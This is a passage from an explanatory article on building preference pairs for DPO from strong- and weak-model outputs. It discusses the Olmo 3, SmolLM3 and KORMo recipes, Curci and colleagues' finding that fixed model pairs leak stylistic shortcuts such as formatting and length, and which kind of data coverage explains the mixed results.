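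For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without visible reasoning, the Olmo 3 team combined pairs of answers from a strong and a weak model with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and found that the two kinds complemented each other. The team also worked to reduce a bias towards long answers. Its first attempts to update the older recipe for judged pairs, using a better judge and newer models to generate the answers, had not improved results.

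SmolLM3 used the same basic idea, according to *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean reasoning model. It describes SmolLM3's strategy as treating larger models' outputs as winners and smaller models' as losers. The KORMo developers built such a dataset from five sizes of Qwen3, with 100,000 responses from each. They had not trained on it for lack of computing power, so although the recipe has spread, the report provides no evidence that it works.

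Reports like these can't isolate the effect of coverage because a new recipe usually changes the prompts, generators, labels and amount of training together, and developers keep the combination that scores best on their benchmarks. Geng and colleagues' comparison with Tülu 3 is more informative because they held the prompts and the starting model fixed. The leading closed developers disclose little about where their preference pairs come from, so open recipes may not represent how the strongest models are trained.

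### When the pairs teach style instead of quality

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found much weaker results when they kept the prompts from the preference data for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 but replaced the responses with pairs from two models of different sizes. The original data, built using many models and a judge, raised the supervised model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The two-model datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. Models from other families also gained less from two-model pairs than from the original data.

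Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models gives away the label. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Guessing the winner from bullet points alone, and tossing a coin when both or neither response has them, is correct

½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 75%

of the time. If the larger model is correct on 70% of problems and the smaller on 50%, the same formula gives only 60% for guessing from correctness. Bullet points are then the better clue, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that. The clue can even vary by subject. If the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in chat, the totals may be equal while the shortcut still works within each subject.

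Length was one such clue in the Qwen3 data, where the 4B model's response was longer than the 0.6B model's in 82% of pairs. In the original dataset, the winner was longer in 55% of pairs. Length barely distinguished the responses in pairs from OLMo 2 models, so Curci and colleagues also examined 11 formatting features. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier using only these features ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. During training, DPO's implicit reward also ranked two-model pairs correctly far more often than the original pairs, but benchmark scores were no better.

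If the shortcut is the problem, using more varied generators should help. Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by benchmark scores and paired responses from different tiers, still without a judge. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B. The gain rose slightly for a third model and not at all for Mistral-7B. It remained well below the gain from the original data. The largest improvements were on IFEval, which was also one of the benchmarks used to rank the generators, so some of the effect may come from better choices of the preferred response.

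The conflict with Geng and colleagues is still unexplained. Curci and colleagues included the pairing that worked for Olmo 3, with winners from Qwen3 32B and losers from Qwen3 0.6B. But they trained different and mostly smaller models, and used a version of DPO that divides each response's implicit reward by its length. Geng and colleagues also found that DPO made their 8-billion-parameter model worse when the winner came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the loser from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. They suspect that training lowered the probability of responses that were better than the model's own. The same could happen when a small model learns from Gemma2 27B over Gemma2 9B, another of Curci and colleagues' pairings, but not when the loser is Qwen3 0.6B.

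### Which kind of coverage accounts for the results

Single-policy coverage, measured by density ratio, can't explain why the recipe works. The clearest case is the heading experiment, where the trained model wrote 81 headings on average, though its training data contained responses with two or three. In the main experiment, the trained model outscored both models that wrote its data, so at least some of its better answers were probably rare in that data.

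Coverage near the starting policy may explain some of the evidence. As the previous section described, Tang and colleagues found that offline training worked when at least one response in each pair came from near the starting policy. Supervised fine-tuning on other models' text can bring the starting policy close to outside responses. Olmo 3, for instance, had already trained on reasoning by QwQ-32B, a model from the same company as Qwen3. But none of these papers measured how close the starting policy was to the outside responses, and models with similar benchmark scores can still produce different text.

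Feature coverage better explains both the successes and the failures. If each response has two features, quality and amount of formatting, and the winner always exceeds the loser by one unit of each, the comparisons reveal only the sum of the two features' weights. A model can then fit every pair by putting weight on quality, formatting or any mixture of them. Adding pairs in which the better response has less formatting separates the two weights. More varied generators can provide such pairs, even if each response remains unlike the trained model's own.

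Developers can't yet use feature coverage to predict which outcome they will get. Nobody in this debate has computed the coefficient for these datasets, and Geng and colleagues succeeded with two-model pairs even though those pairs presumably carried some stylistic clues too. They also needed a weaker result than the coverage theorems guarantee. Those theorems compare the trained policy with the best policy, or with the best one that the data covers. A developer who only wants to improve on the current model needs pairs whose responses differ in roughly the right direction, and has to decide when to stop training.
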